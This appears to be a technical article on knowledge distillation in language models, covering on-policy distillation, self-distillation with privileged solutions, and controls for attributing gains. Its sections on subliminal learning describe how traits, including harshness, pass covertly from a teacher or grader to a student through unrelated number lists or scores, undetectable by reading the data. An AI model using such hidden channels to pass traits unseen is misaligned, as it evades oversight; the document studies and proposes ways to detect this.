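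This seems to conflict with the shuffling experiment, but the two studies used different networks and settings. Furlanello and colleagues trained on the teacher's outputs without softening them, while Yuan and colleagues searched for good temperatures and mixing weights. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) also gives a reason to think some of the transfer is real. Distilled students beat students trained with label smoothing. Label smoothing also made a teacher more accurate but worse at teaching, apparently because it erased the information about which classes an example resembles. Losing that information wouldn't matter if distillation were only regularization.

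Distillation can evidently help a student both by passing on the teacher's knowledge and by softening the training targets. A developer who compares a distilled student only with one trained on plain labels will credit the teacher with any gain that softer targets alone would have produced. Training another student on handmade probabilities is an easy way to measure that gain.

### Students that don't match their teachers

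A student that has absorbed its teacher's knowledge should make similar predictions. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) tested this on CIFAR-100 in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, using a teacher that averaged the predictions of five networks. Even with the best of the many ways they tried to vary the training images, student and teacher agreed on only 86% of test images.

Some of that agreement doesn't come from teaching, since two accurate models will often both be right. To account for this, Stanton and colleagues distilled another student in the same way from an unrelated teacher and compared it with the original teacher. This student often agreed with the original teacher nearly as well as that teacher's own student did.

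A lack of capacity can't explain the mismatch, because students with the same design as their teachers didn't match them either. With one smaller network, agreement reached only 83% after 5,000 passes through the data, even on the training images. Agreement rose to nearly 100% when the student's starting weights were more than a third of the way from random values to the teacher's final ones, which shows that matching weights existed but ordinary training failed to find them.

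The mismatch between student and teacher could be useful. When the two had the same design, students that matched their teacher more closely were less accurate, since a student can only beat its teacher by disagreeing with it. This supports the view that the gain comes from regularization. When the teacher was made of three networks and was much more accurate than any single one, closer matching helped slightly, as expected if knowledge were being transferred.

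*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) found a similar pattern in language models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Distillation improved mathematics performance by 10.4% for the smallest Qwen model and 0.2% for the largest, compared with fine-tuning alone. In mathematics, students that agreed more with their teachers didn't reliably perform better. The teacher's own score also made little difference, but a teacher without fine-tuning on the task could reduce a student's performance by up to 40%. The study also found that good students often didn't reproduce their teachers' reasoning, but the researchers measured this by overlap in wording, so a student that reasoned the same way in different words would have scored poorly.

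A student can also resemble its teacher without gaining its abilities. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* cites *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, a 2023 paper by Gudibande and colleagues, for the finding that students can pick up a teacher's style and confidence but not necessarily its factual accuracy. Every answer has a confident tone, so a student needs far fewer examples to learn it than to learn a collection of obscure facts. An evaluator that gives too much weight to style would record a large gain for such a student.

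### A stronger teacher that scores every token

In on-policy distillation, where the teacher scores each token of the student's own text, the student minimizes the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. It is "reverse" because the average is over the student's text and not the teacher's. In practice, each token earns a reward equal to the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. A token that the student gave 50% and the teacher 1% earns $\ln(0.01/0.5)$, or about −3.9.

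The reward measures how likely a token is under the teacher model, not whether it is correct. In Thinking Machines Lab's example, a student model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic, ignoring that ice melts. The teacher penalized the tokens that began the mistaken reasoning but not the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the preceding text.

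On-policy distillation can be very efficient. Alibaba's Qwen3 team started from a model that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab used the method to raise an 8-billion-parameter model's score on the same test from 60% to 70% in about 150 training steps. The lab estimated that reaching 70% by further imitating written solutions would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computation.

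Their teacher was also an 8-billion-parameter model, which they found worked slightly better than the 32-billion one. It had already gone through Qwen's full training for reasoning, so it had plenty to teach a student of the same size. No run used a teacher that knew no more than the student, so the experiment can't show how much of the ten-point gain came from transfer.

*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares two teachers for a 1.5-billion-parameter student that had learned from DeepSeek's R1. One was a 7-billion-parameter model from the same training pipeline, and the other was a copy of the student that had improved through reinforcement learning. The larger teacher was slightly better at mathematics, but the student gained nothing from it. The student gained more than 80% of the difference between their scores when it learned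 from its improved copy.

Li and colleagues then reversed the roles, making the improved copy the student. With either the original 1.5-billion-parameter model or the 7-billion-parameter model as teacher, the student's performance fell back to about its level before reinforcement learning, even though the 7-billion model scored slightly higher than the student. They conclude that a higher score doesn't imply new knowledge. A larger model from the same pipeline may simply have fitted the same data more closely.

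The teacher's way of reasoning also has to be compatible with the student's. Li and colleagues compared two 4-billion-parameter teachers with broadly similar scores. The student learned more from the teacher whose likely next tokens initially overlapped more with its own, and this advantage remained after the two teachers' overlap with the student evened out. On-policy distillation from the less compatible teacher worked better when the student was first trained to imitate that teacher's written solutions.

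Most surprisingly, the 7-billion-parameter teacher that failed gave rewards that distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as the successful teacher's did. Given one right answer and one wrong one, it gave the right one the higher average reward 75% of the time, compared with 73% for the successful teacher. So a signal can contain useful information that training fails to use. Li and colleagues suspect that the updates from different tokens partly cancelled out, but they didn't test this.

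Even a good teacher is more useful in some situations than in others. When Li and colleagues let the teacher take over unfinished solutions, its accuracy advantage over the student fell from 37 points after 1,000 tokens to 2 points after 16,000. In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues compared the update produced by the teacher's signal with their estimate of the update that would most improve the student's chance of success. The two matched much better on wrong attempts than on right ones, where the signal tended to be noisy.

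The most useful comparison for attributing a gain changes only what the teacher has learned. In *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) distilled an 8-billion-parameter teacher into a 1.7-billion-parameter student, with and without first training the teacher by reinforcement learning. The student scored 79.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, when the teacher had been trained this way. It scored 7.8 points lower when the teacher had not, which is below the 75.9% it reached when it was trained by reinforcement learning itself.

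The student gained those 7.8 points by transfer from the teacher, which had first gained them in training by attempting problems with checkable answers. Attributing an improvement to the teacher's knowledge doesn't show where that knowledge came from.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a teacher model can pass on a trait to a student through unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they prompted a teacher to be obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. A student fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes became obsessed with cats too, and might answer "Purrfect!" when asked about its favourite animal. The effect was reliable for GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also appeared in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

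Fine-tuning on any list of numbers might change which animals a model names, so the experiment needs a control. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) compares each student with one trained on numbers from a teacher without the trait. It also checks that the student doesn't produce the animal's name more often everywhere, even in arithmetic.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why a shared starting point matters. Suppose teacher and student both start from weights $\theta_0$. The teacher takes one small step $\delta=-a\nabla L(\theta_0)$ that reduces some loss $L$, such as a loss that is low when the model prefers cats. On any input $x$, this changes the teacher's output by about $J_x\delta$, where the matrix $J_x$ describes how the output responds to each weight. Now the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference between its output and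 the teacher's. With a learning rate of $\eta$, that step is

$$\Delta=\eta\,J_x^{\top}J_x\,\delta,$$

and it changes the cat loss by about

$$\nabla L\cdot\Delta=-\frac{\eta}{a}\,\lVert J_x\delta\rVert^2\le 0.$$

A squared length can't be negative, so to this order of approximation, imitating the teacher never increases the cat loss, and reduces it whenever the teacher's output on $x$ has changed. This holds even if $x$ has nothing to do with cats. But if the student starts from different weights, its own matrix replaces one of the two copies of $J_x$. The result is then no longer a square, so the step could increase or reduce the cat loss.

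The same thing can happen with a skill. Cloud and colleagues trained a teacher model only to recognize digits, but gave it three extra outputs that had no purpose. A student with the same starting weights learned to reproduce those three outputs on images of random noise. As *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains, the student's training included no digits, labels or digit outputs from the teacher. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that the student still recognized over 50% of real digits; guessing would give 10%.

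The theorem covers only one small step, and researchers disagree about what happens over a full training run. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) attributes the digit result to student updates that stay aligned with the teacher's skill throughout training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* argues that language models learn a fixed shift in their internal activity, but finds that this doesn't explain the digit classifier. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to low-rank adapters, but they can't be the whole explanation because the digit classifier shows the effect when all of its weights are trainable.

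In ordinary distillation, the student's starting weights seem to matter much less. Stanton and colleagues found that students agreed with their teachers on 77% of test images whether or not the two had started from the same random weights. A student can learn about photographs from real photographs whatever weights it starts from, but it can learn about digits from noise only because it shares its starting weights with the teacher.

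### Traits in preference labels and scores

A grader that only compares or scores the policy's outputs gives the policy no text to imitate. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a grader can still pass on a trait. A neutral Qwen model wrote five number lists for each prompt, and a copy of the model, prompted to love a certain animal, served as the grader. The researchers measured how much the animal prompt raised the probability the grader gave each list. They marked the list with the largest increase as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected, then trained the policy on these pairs with DPO.

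The policy's preference for cats rose by 5.5 points compared with a control, and fell by 7.9 points when Magistrali and colleagues reversed the labels. The changes were +9.5 and −3.7 points for lions, but only +0.3 and −1.1 for pandas. The researchers describe the channel as one bit per pair, but the grader also chose which two of the five lists to use. There are 20 ways to choose a best and a worst list, so each pair could carry up to 4.3 bits.

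Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested transfer through scores alone. Policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters wrote lists of numbers or made-up words, and the grader scored each list by the log-probability it assigned to that list. The grader was the policy's own starting model, with a prompt or fine-tuning that gave it a preference for a particular animal. They paired each run with another whose grader preferred a different animal, so that any change both graders caused would cancel out.

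The trait reached the policy in 17 of 46 usable combinations of model, grader, text type and animal pair, after correction for the number of tests. In two of the combinations, Kim and Choi replaced both graders' scores with the average of the two, and the transfer disappeared even though the policy changed as much as before. This is good evidence that the difference between the graders' scores carried the trait. The effects were small. A typical one changed the relative odds of the two animals' names by about 7%, and the policy's actual answers changed detectably in only two combinations.

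Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with less benign traits. A grader that favored harsh answers led a Qwen policy to describe itself as harsher, even though the grader scored only invented words. The policy's estimated choices between "harsh" and "gentle" shifted by less than one percentage point.

Both studies used the grader's internal probabilities, which gave the trait a better chance of passing than usual, since most graders give a verdict in words. When Magistrali and colleagues asked the prompted grader to name the better list, training on its labels produced less preference for the animal than training on the reversed labels did. With a grader fine-tuned to have the trait, results were in the expected direction for lions and pandas but not for cats. So far, there is little evidence that hidden traits pass through ordinary written verdicts.

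### What a reader of the feedback can miss

Reading the feedback would not have revealed the trait in any of these experiments. In Kim and Choi's number lists, a grader that loved an animal slightly preferred larger or smaller numbers, in a direction unrelated to the animal's real size. With invented words, it preferred letters from the animal's name. Average scores would not have revealed the trait either, because at least 96% of the graders' effect on the scores was the same for both animals.

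Comparing graders is more promising, although the developer first has to guess which trait might transfer. The developer can give two graders prompts that differ only in that trait, have them score the same outputs, and check whether the difference in scores favours outputs that would push the policy towards the trait. For traits such as harshness, Kim and Choi's measurements before training correctly identified the three combinations in which no transfer appeared.

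A grader from another model family seems to reduce the risk. Kim and Choi detected no transfer with such a grader in any of the 46 combinations, or in 16 combinations with larger graders. But it can still pass on preferences that are visible in the text, such as favoring long answers, because any policy can learn those from the scores.

The digit classifier raises the same problem for measuring gains. If the grader is a better-trained copy of the policy, finding no answers in its feedback doesn't rule out that it passed on knowledge, because noise was enough to teach a copy of the classifier to read digits. Nobody in these studies passed on a skill through scores alone, and the effects on preferences were small, so any hidden contribution may well be small too. Measuring it would take a second run with an equally capable grader from an unrelated model family.

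## Teachers that see the answer

A developer without a stronger model can still make a better-informed teacher by showing a worked solution to a copy of the student. In this method, called on-policy self-distillation, the student attempts a problem and the copy, which can see the solution, scores every token of the attempt. Because the teacher and student have the same weights, the student's gain should measure the value of the solution. Several studies from 2026 tested this by removing the solution or replacing it with a wrong one, and much of the gain remained.

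### One model in two roles

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, introduced the version that most of these studies build on. One step of training works like this:

1. The student receives a problem $x$ and writes a response $y$ of at most 1,024 tokens.
2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the model from before training, receives the problem, a reference solution $s$ and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. It writes nothing. It reads the student's response and, at each position, gives a probability for every possible next token.
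3. The algorithm compares these probabilities with the student's own at the same positions.
4. It then adjusts the student's weights to bring the two closer together.

Write $p_t$ for the student's probabilities at position $t$ and $q_t$ for the teacher's:

$$p_t(v)=\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t}),\qquad q_t(v)=\pi_{\theta_0}(v\mid x,s,y_{<t}).$$

The loss is the average divergence between them over the student's response:

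$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,s}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t\sum_v q_t(v)\log\frac{q_t(v)}{p_t(v)}\Big].$$

Its gradient with respect to the student's logit for token $v$ is proportional to $p_t(v)-q_t(v)$, so training raises the logit of any token to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the student does. Suppose the student has written "the area is" and assigns 50% to "12" and 30% to "6" as the next token. A teacher whose solution ends in 6 might assign 90% to "6", and the update then makes the student more likely to write "6" after that text. The content of the solution could reach the student's weights this way, even though the student's prompt never contains the solution.

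Zhao and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on competition-style mathematics and tested them on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the 2025 HMMT tournament. After 100 steps, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 37.1% to 42.5%. Reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards reached 37.7% at its best, although it used eight attempts per problem of up to 16,000 tokens each. Direct imitation of the reference solutions lowered the score to 35.8%. The larger models gained less, with increases of 0.2 points at 4 billion parameters and 1.6 points at 8 billion.

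In principle, the method has a built-in control. If the teacher were given the same prompt as the student, without the solution, the two would produce identical probabilities, so the loss would be zero and training would not change the student. Any initial difference between them must therefore come from the added text.

### A teacher in thinking mode

The control fails because the teacher in the original recipe differs from the student in a second way. Qwen3 models can answer directly or in thinking mode, where they first write out long reasoning with doubts and corrections. Zhao and colleagues had the student answer directly during training, while the teacher scored those answers in thinking mode. They chose this pairing because it gave the largest differences on mathematical tokens and the best results. They also ran the final test in thinking mode.

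Shrestha and Tessier separate the two differences with a reference-free control, a teacher in the same mode but without the solution. Let $T$ be the probabilities of the full teacher, $N$ those of the reference-free teacher and $S$ those of the student. Then

$$\log T-\log S=(\log T-\log N)+(\log N-\log S).$$

The first bracket is the effect of the solution and the second is the effect of the mode. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at the start of training, the solution accounted for 46% of the total difference on mathematics problems and 39% on science problems, but removing the solution hardly changed the students' scores. On four mathematics tests taken without thinking mode, the untrained model averaged 35.6%, the student trained by the full teacher averaged 59.4%, and the student trained by the reference-free teacher averaged 60.3%. In the science runs, the two students' scores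 differed by 0.1 points.

Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, show how much the mode itself is worth. Averaged over three Qwen3 models and four mathematics competitions, the untrained models scored 15.8% when they answered directly and 53.5% in thinking mode. They then trained the models with different pairings and tested them in thinking mode:

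| Student's attempts | Teacher's mode | Solution shown | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | – | 53.5% |
| Direct | Thinking | Yes | 56.2% |
| Direct | Thinking | No | 55.4% |
| Thinking | Thinking | Yes | 50.7% |
| Thinking | Direct | Yes | 36.6% |

The only pairing that helped was a thinking teacher scoring direct answers. It gained 2.7 points, or 1.9 when the teacher didn't see the solution. A thinking teacher without the solution knows no more than the policy, so that run is type E, and the transfer gain is the remaining 0.8 points, averaged across the models. Without the solution, the 4-billion-parameter model did 2.1 points worse, the 8-billion one 0.5 points worse and the smallest one 0.2 points better. With a single training seed, differences of this size could easily be noise.

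### Six versions of the same solution

Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) tested whether a student learns more when its teacher sees a fuller solution, in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* They built AMPLE-MATH, a set of 5,319 problems, each with six versions of its solution. All six end with the same answer, but they range from the answer alone to the complete reasoning of a model that solved the problem. As in the original recipe, the teacher was in thinking mode during training and the student answered directly. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 1,536 of the problems and tested it in thinking mode on another 384.

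| What the teacher saw besides the problem | Average length in tokens | Gain over the untrained model, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1.80 |
| The answer to a different problem | 13 | 1.67 |
| The correct answer | 13 | 2.41 |
| The central idea and the answer | 76 | 2.15 |
| The key steps | 284 | 2.80 |
| A clean solution | 526 | 3.10 |
| A prose summary of the reasoning | 841 | 2.54 |
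| The full reasoning trace | 4,916 | 2.38 |

The reference-free student achieved more than half of the best gain. Longer references didn't reliably help, and the full trace did no better than a 13-token answer. The clean solution added 1.30 points to the reference-free result, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 2.41, but this advantage was no longer significant after Zhang and colleagues corrected for comparing six versions with the control. Without the correction, the chance of at least one interval excluding zero would be up to about one in four even if none of the versions had any effect.

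The largest gains came on problems that the untrained model never solved in four direct attempts. In thinking mode, it solved them 62% of the time. Training probably made an existing ability easier to reach, since both modes use the same weights.

The case for showing the teacher the solution is stronger with SmolLM3-3B, a model from another family. After 50 steps, the student whose teacher saw the full trace scored 2.0 points higher than the reference-free student. By step 100, every version had fallen below the untrained model, though the drop was smaller with the full trace.

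A reference that helps a student can become harmful when the student's attempts change. When Zhang and colleagues had the students write their training attempts in thinking mode, training made both model families worse instead of better, although the references and tests were the same. Li and colleagues' thinking students also got worse. One possible reason is that the full trace shifted the teacher's probabilities in favour of correct attempts when the attempts were direct, but in favour of incorrect ones when they were in thinking mode. The teacher also supervised a smaller share of the longer attempts, because the loss still covered only the first 1,024 tokens.

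### Wrong answers and other problems' solutions

Giving the teacher a wrong answer is a useful control because its input keeps the same form but no longer contains the correct answer. Li and colleagues tried this with both student and teacher in thinking mode, so a difference in mode could not explain any gain. They used problems with whole-number answers and gave the teacher only the answer. The table shows average scores after 50 steps.

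| Answer shown to the teacher | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo-3-7B-Think |
|---|---|---|
| None, untrained model | 34.0% | 63.5% |
| Correct | 39.9% | 57.4% |
| Correct, but written differently | 41.5% | 58.4% |
| Wrong, changed by a fixed rule | 42.2% | 58.9% |
| Wrong, changed at random | 40.8% | 56.9% |

The wrong answers worked slightly better than the right ones for Qwen, but both kinds harmed OLMo. The choice of training problems mattered more than whether the answers were correct. Qwen reached only 35.7% with correct answers to randomly selected problems. Li and colleagues suggest that an answer in the prompt can act as an instruction to reconsider the attempt, which would explain why it need not be correct.

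Training can also work without the correct worked solutions. In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher the solution to a different problem and told it that the problem was different. Student and teacher both answered directly. Averaged over three competitions, Qwen3-8B scored 20.4% before training, 31.1% after training with the correct solutions and 41.4% after training with other problems' solutions. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 18.7%, 23.1% and 26.1% under the same three conditions.

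They then simplified the context further with the 4-billion-parameter model. Repeating a single algebra problem and its solution throughout training gave a score of 28.5%, and the same solution with an error that changed its answer gave 29.6%. Physics problems with solutions left the model below its untrained score, though, and the example "1+1" lowered the score to 4%, with responses averaging 19,000 tokens. So the teacher's prompt had to contain a substantial piece of mathematics, but the mathematics could be about something else and could be wrong.

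Their reference-free control is a misleading baseline. The teacher had no solution and ran in the same mode as the student, so it should have had nothing to teach, and the student should have stayed near 18.7%. Instead, the student fell below 1%. Compared with that run, the correct solution seems to add 22 points, but most of that gap comes from the control's failure. The untrained model is a safer baseline here, and against it the correct solution adds 4.4 points, less than an unrelated solution did.

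Zhang and colleagues got a different result when they replaced solutions in this way. With a thinking teacher, Qwen3-1.7B scored about two points lower when the teacher saw another problem's clean solution or key steps instead of the genuine text, and both differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests. These students still beat the untrained model by 0.7 and 1.6 points, slightly less than the student whose teacher saw no reference. So in their setup, the right solution may have added a little and the wrong one nothing. The comparisons used one training run each, as did those of Ichihara and colleagues, so either result could partly reflect luck in training.

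### Training away from the teacher

The loss that these studies use differs from the one above in a detail that can reverse its meaning. Zhao and colleagues found that a few stylistic tokens, such as "wait" or "so", produced much larger differences than mathematical tokens did and dominated training. They therefore capped the contribution of each vocabulary token at a small value $\epsilon$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clip}}=\sum_v\min\Big(q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)},\;\epsilon\Big).$$

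He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*, worked out what this capped loss trains the student to do. A contribution above the cap is a constant, so it has no gradient. Let $C$ be the set of capped tokens, $U$ the set of all the others, and $Q_C$ and $Q_U$ the total probabilities that the teacher gives to each set. Only the tokens in $U$ still affect training, and for them the loss is $-\sum_{v\in U}q(v)\log p(v)$ plus a constant. Because raising one logit lowers the probabilities of all other tokens, the gradient with respect to the logit $z_j$ is

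$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{clip}}}{\partial z_j}=Q_U\,p(j)-q(j)\,\mathbf{1}[j\in U].$$

Ordinary distillation towards a target $r$ has the gradient $p(j)-r(j)$. Setting the two equal gives the target that the capped loss is really using:

$$r(j)=q(j)\,\mathbf{1}[j\in U]+Q_C\,p(j).$$

Suppose the only possible next tokens are "so", "wait" and "but". The teacher has seen the solution and wants to press on, so it favours "so":

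| Token | Student $p$ | Teacher $q$ | Target $r$ under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "so" | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| "wait" | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| "but" | 10% | 5% | 13% |

The contribution of "so" is $0.8\ln(0.8/0.6)\approx 0.23$, which is over the cap. The other two contributions are negative, so they are under it. With $Q_C=0.8$, the target for "so" is $0.8\times 60\%=48\%$, and the target for "wait" is $15\%+0.8\times 30\%=39\%$. The student therefore learns to say "so" less often than its current 60% and "wait" more often than its current 30%, although the teacher gives "so" a higher probability than the student does and "wait" a lower one.

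He and colleagues observed this in training. Without the cap, Qwen3-1.7B moved closer to its teacher, its responses shrank from 3,900 to 2,500 tokens, and its AIME 2024 score fell from 14.8% to about 9.4%. This fits the imitation gap, since the student may have learned to skip checks that only the teacher could do without. With the cap, the students moved away from their teachers and improved. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 26.3% to 49.6%, while its responses grew from 5,800 to about 13,200 tokens.

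They then reversed the teacher on purpose. The new target was proportional to $p^{n+1}/q^n$, which favours whatever the student finds more likely than the teacher does. With $n=1$ in the example above, "wait" rises from 30% to 48%. To test whether the solutions mattered, they gave each teacher the solution to a randomly chosen other problem. Student and teacher both answered directly. The table compares the AIME 2024 scores after 30 steps with the scores that Zhao and colleagues report for the untrained models in thinking mode:

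| Model | Untrained, direct | Reversed teacher with irrelevant solutions, direct | Untrained, thinking mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.4% | 40.0% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.1% | 60.4% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.1% | 71.5% | 75.8% |

Gains of 26 to 44 points cannot be the result of learning solutions that had nothing to do with the problems and that the training pushed away from. The last column suggests where they came from. None of the trained models did better than the same model already did with thinking mode on, so the training seems to have made direct answers more like thinking ones. (The two studies sampled answers with different settings, so the columns are only roughly comparable.)

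Relevant and irrelevant solutions also had similar effects on the teacher. When both noticeably changed a token's probability, they changed it in the same direction more than 91% of the time. The tokens they affected most were words like "maybe", "however" and "wait". He and colleagues conclude that these teachers are "thinking switches" that control how much the student reasons.

It is less clear how far this explains the other studies. He and colleagues set the cap at 0.0000001, which removes almost every token to which the teacher gives a higher probability than the student does. Zhang and colleagues and Li and colleagues used 0.05, which removes only larger disagreements. If the student gives a token 60% and the teacher 62%, the contribution is about 0.02, which is below the 0.05 cap, so the student still moves towards the teacher. Even so, when Li and colleagues trained ten models on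 responses of up to 1,024 tokens, the measured divergence from the teacher rose in eight of them. Some of that rise may come from changes in the text that the students wrote.

The small cap may also explain a surprising result from Shrestha and Tessier. With a teacher that answered directly, their 8-billion-parameter student averaged 59.5% on mathematics after training with correct solutions and 67.6% with mismatched ones. They used the same cap as He and colleagues in those runs, so the student may have been learning mainly to depart from its teacher. If so, the comparison is weak evidence about which solutions are better for training.

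### Longer responses

Some of these gains came with much longer responses. The best students in He and colleagues' reversed training wrote roughly four to six times as much as the untrained models. Length is therefore a confounder. A model that writes more can try more approaches and catch more of its own mistakes, which could raise its score even without any benefit from the solution.

Zhang and colleagues found a case where the ranking depended on response length. When the trained Qwen students answered directly, the reference-free student beat the full-trace student by 10.8 points. It also wrote longer responses, and when the researchers graded only the first 4,096 tokens of each, the full-trace student scored higher, a reversal that a comparison at a single length would have missed. Both rankings are valid, the first for developers who can allow long responses and the second for those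 who can't.

Ichihara and colleagues ran the same kind of check by cutting saved responses at various lengths. For the 4-billion-parameter model, training with other problems' solutions was better than training with the correct ones at nearly every length, so longer responses can't explain that advantage. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the two were about equal at short lengths, and the advantage appeared only at longer ones.

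Longer responses are not enough by themselves, either. He and colleagues ran their reversed training with a teacher that saw only the final answer, on attempts that had reached that answer. Response length grew from 3,900 tokens to nearly 33,000, but the best score during training was only 1.9 points above the starting score. They found that a full solution changes how the teacher treats words that reopen a line of reasoning, so pushing the student away from that teacher produces more reconsideration. A matching answer mainly changes when the teacher predicts the response will end, so pushing the student away from it mostly delays the ending.

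Responses can also grow so long that accuracy drops. With full solutions and strong reversal, they reached the 32,768-token limit within 50 to 60 steps, so all of them were cut off before the answer and accuracy fell to zero. The same run would have looked like a large success if stopped at step 30 and a complete failure if stopped at step 60, although what the teacher knew had not changed.

### Where the solution does help

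Some evidence favours showing the teacher the correct solution. Shrestha and Tessier found no consistent benefit for students with 8 billion parameters, but smaller students did benefit in mathematics. With a thinking teacher, the solution improved the 4-billion-parameter model on all three competitions and the 1.7-billion-parameter model on two. In science, the solution gave the 4-billion-parameter model no advantage, and the smallest model did better without it on all three tests.

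Reference solutions are plausibly more useful to small models, which have fewer correct attempts of their own to learn from. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Tan and Hong, 2026) instead gave the teacher one of the student's own correct attempts, which it used to correct one of the student's failed attempts. At 8 billion parameters, this method scored 65.6%, slightly better than the 64.8% from reference solutions. At smaller sizes, reference solutions did better overall. The comparison isn't exact, because Tan and Hong's method also included reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards.

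The best context may be less specific than a solution. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, had a large model turn each solution into three short hints: the name of a suitable strategy, a way of framing the problem, and the problem's category. The hints averaged 18 to 39 tokens, compared with 657 for a full solution. The table gives average scores on three competitions, using the best checkpoint for each.

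| What the teacher saw | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 35.9% | 60.3% | 62.1% |
| Full solution | 43.9% | 63.4% | 66.7% |
| Strategy | 40.8% | 64.1% | 68.2% |
| Framing | 42.8% | 64.8% | 66.9% |
| Category | 43.6% | 64.6% | 67.2% |
| Final answer only | 42.1% | 63.6% | 66.8% |

The full solution was best only for the smallest model. For the two larger models, the framing and category hints also beat it on average over three training seeds. The differences between contexts are mostly small compared with the gain they share. A category such as "geometry, circles" contains very little of any solution, yet it produced most of the gain that the full solution did, or more. The teachers were in thinking mode, which may explain most of the shared gain, but the main comparison has no reference-free run to check this.

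Context helps more when it explains how to do something. Robert and Qader describe an experiment in which a stronger teacher trained a weaker student. The student scored 63.0% on C-Eval, a Chinese examination benchmark, when the teacher had no extra information, 59.5% when it had the final answer, and 71.3% when it had hints for each step that left the student to carry out the work. The 8.3-point gain from hints over no information is much larger than any in the AMPLE-MATH comparison. Robert and Qader also report good results from critiques that follow the student's own attempt step by step.

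Extra information doesn't always help a stronger teacher, though. In experiments by He and colleagues, a 1.7-billion-parameter student distilled from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen teacher averaged 53.6% over seven benchmarks when the teacher didn't see reference solutions and 51.2% when it did. The teacher was already much better than the student, so it could teach plenty without the solutions. Seeing them made its signal worse, probably because the teacher explored less.

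A context that helps one model can also harm another. Robert and Qader describe work in which privileged information improved ordinary instruction-following models but reduced the scores of thinking models by up to 17%. A complete solution gave the best results when the student had to answer briefly, but the effect reversed as the student was allowed longer answers. Li and colleagues likewise found a small benefit when training attempts stopped at 256 tokens. Across five models with matched modes, scores were 0.9 points above the untrained score with the correct solution and 0.7 points below it with an unrelated one. At 1,024 tokens, scores were 1.0 point below it with either solution.

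### Not transferred, or not transferable

These controls show that the correct solution often added little to scores on new problems. He and colleagues go further in their title, saying that privileged teachers "were never about teaching knowledge". The experiments don't support a claim that general, because a solution that fails to transfer under one procedure could still transfer under another.

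The capped loss is one reason. With a very small cap, the loss no longer pushes up the tokens that the solution makes more likely, so the student has almost no way to learn the solution's steps. We should expect it to fail to learn them, whatever the solution contains. Removing the cap makes this learning possible again, and the students in He and colleagues' experiments then got worse. So we know that the uncapped loss transferred the teacher's reluctance to explore, but we can't tell from the drop in score whether it also transferred some mathematics.

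The teacher may also have had few chances to use the solution. It comments only on text that the student wrote, and in most of these runs that text stopped at 1,024 tokens. In Li and colleagues' tests on competition problems, the Qwen3 models' direct answers averaged about 5,500 tokens and their thinking responses about 18,000. Training problems may be easier, but many attempts probably ended well before the final answer. If an attempt started on a different route from the reference solution, most of the solution's steps would not have applied to it.

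This kind of transfer is also hard to detect in mathematics. A worked solution follows from the problem, and these models could already solve many of the problems in thinking mode. The untrained Qwen3-1.7B solved about 80% of the AMPLE-MATH test, which left little for a solution to add. The test problems were also new, so anything a student had learned from the training solutions would show only where the same methods applied. Training was short too. The 100 steps run by He and colleagues covered at most 3,200 problems, with little opportunity to repeat any of them.

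Most of the evidence comes from Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Robert and Qader warn that even random rewards can raise scores in the Qwen family, and that one question on a 30-question competition is worth more than three points. SmolLM3 and OLMo have given different results, in opposite directions. These experiments don't show whether a much larger model would make better use of a solution or need it even less.

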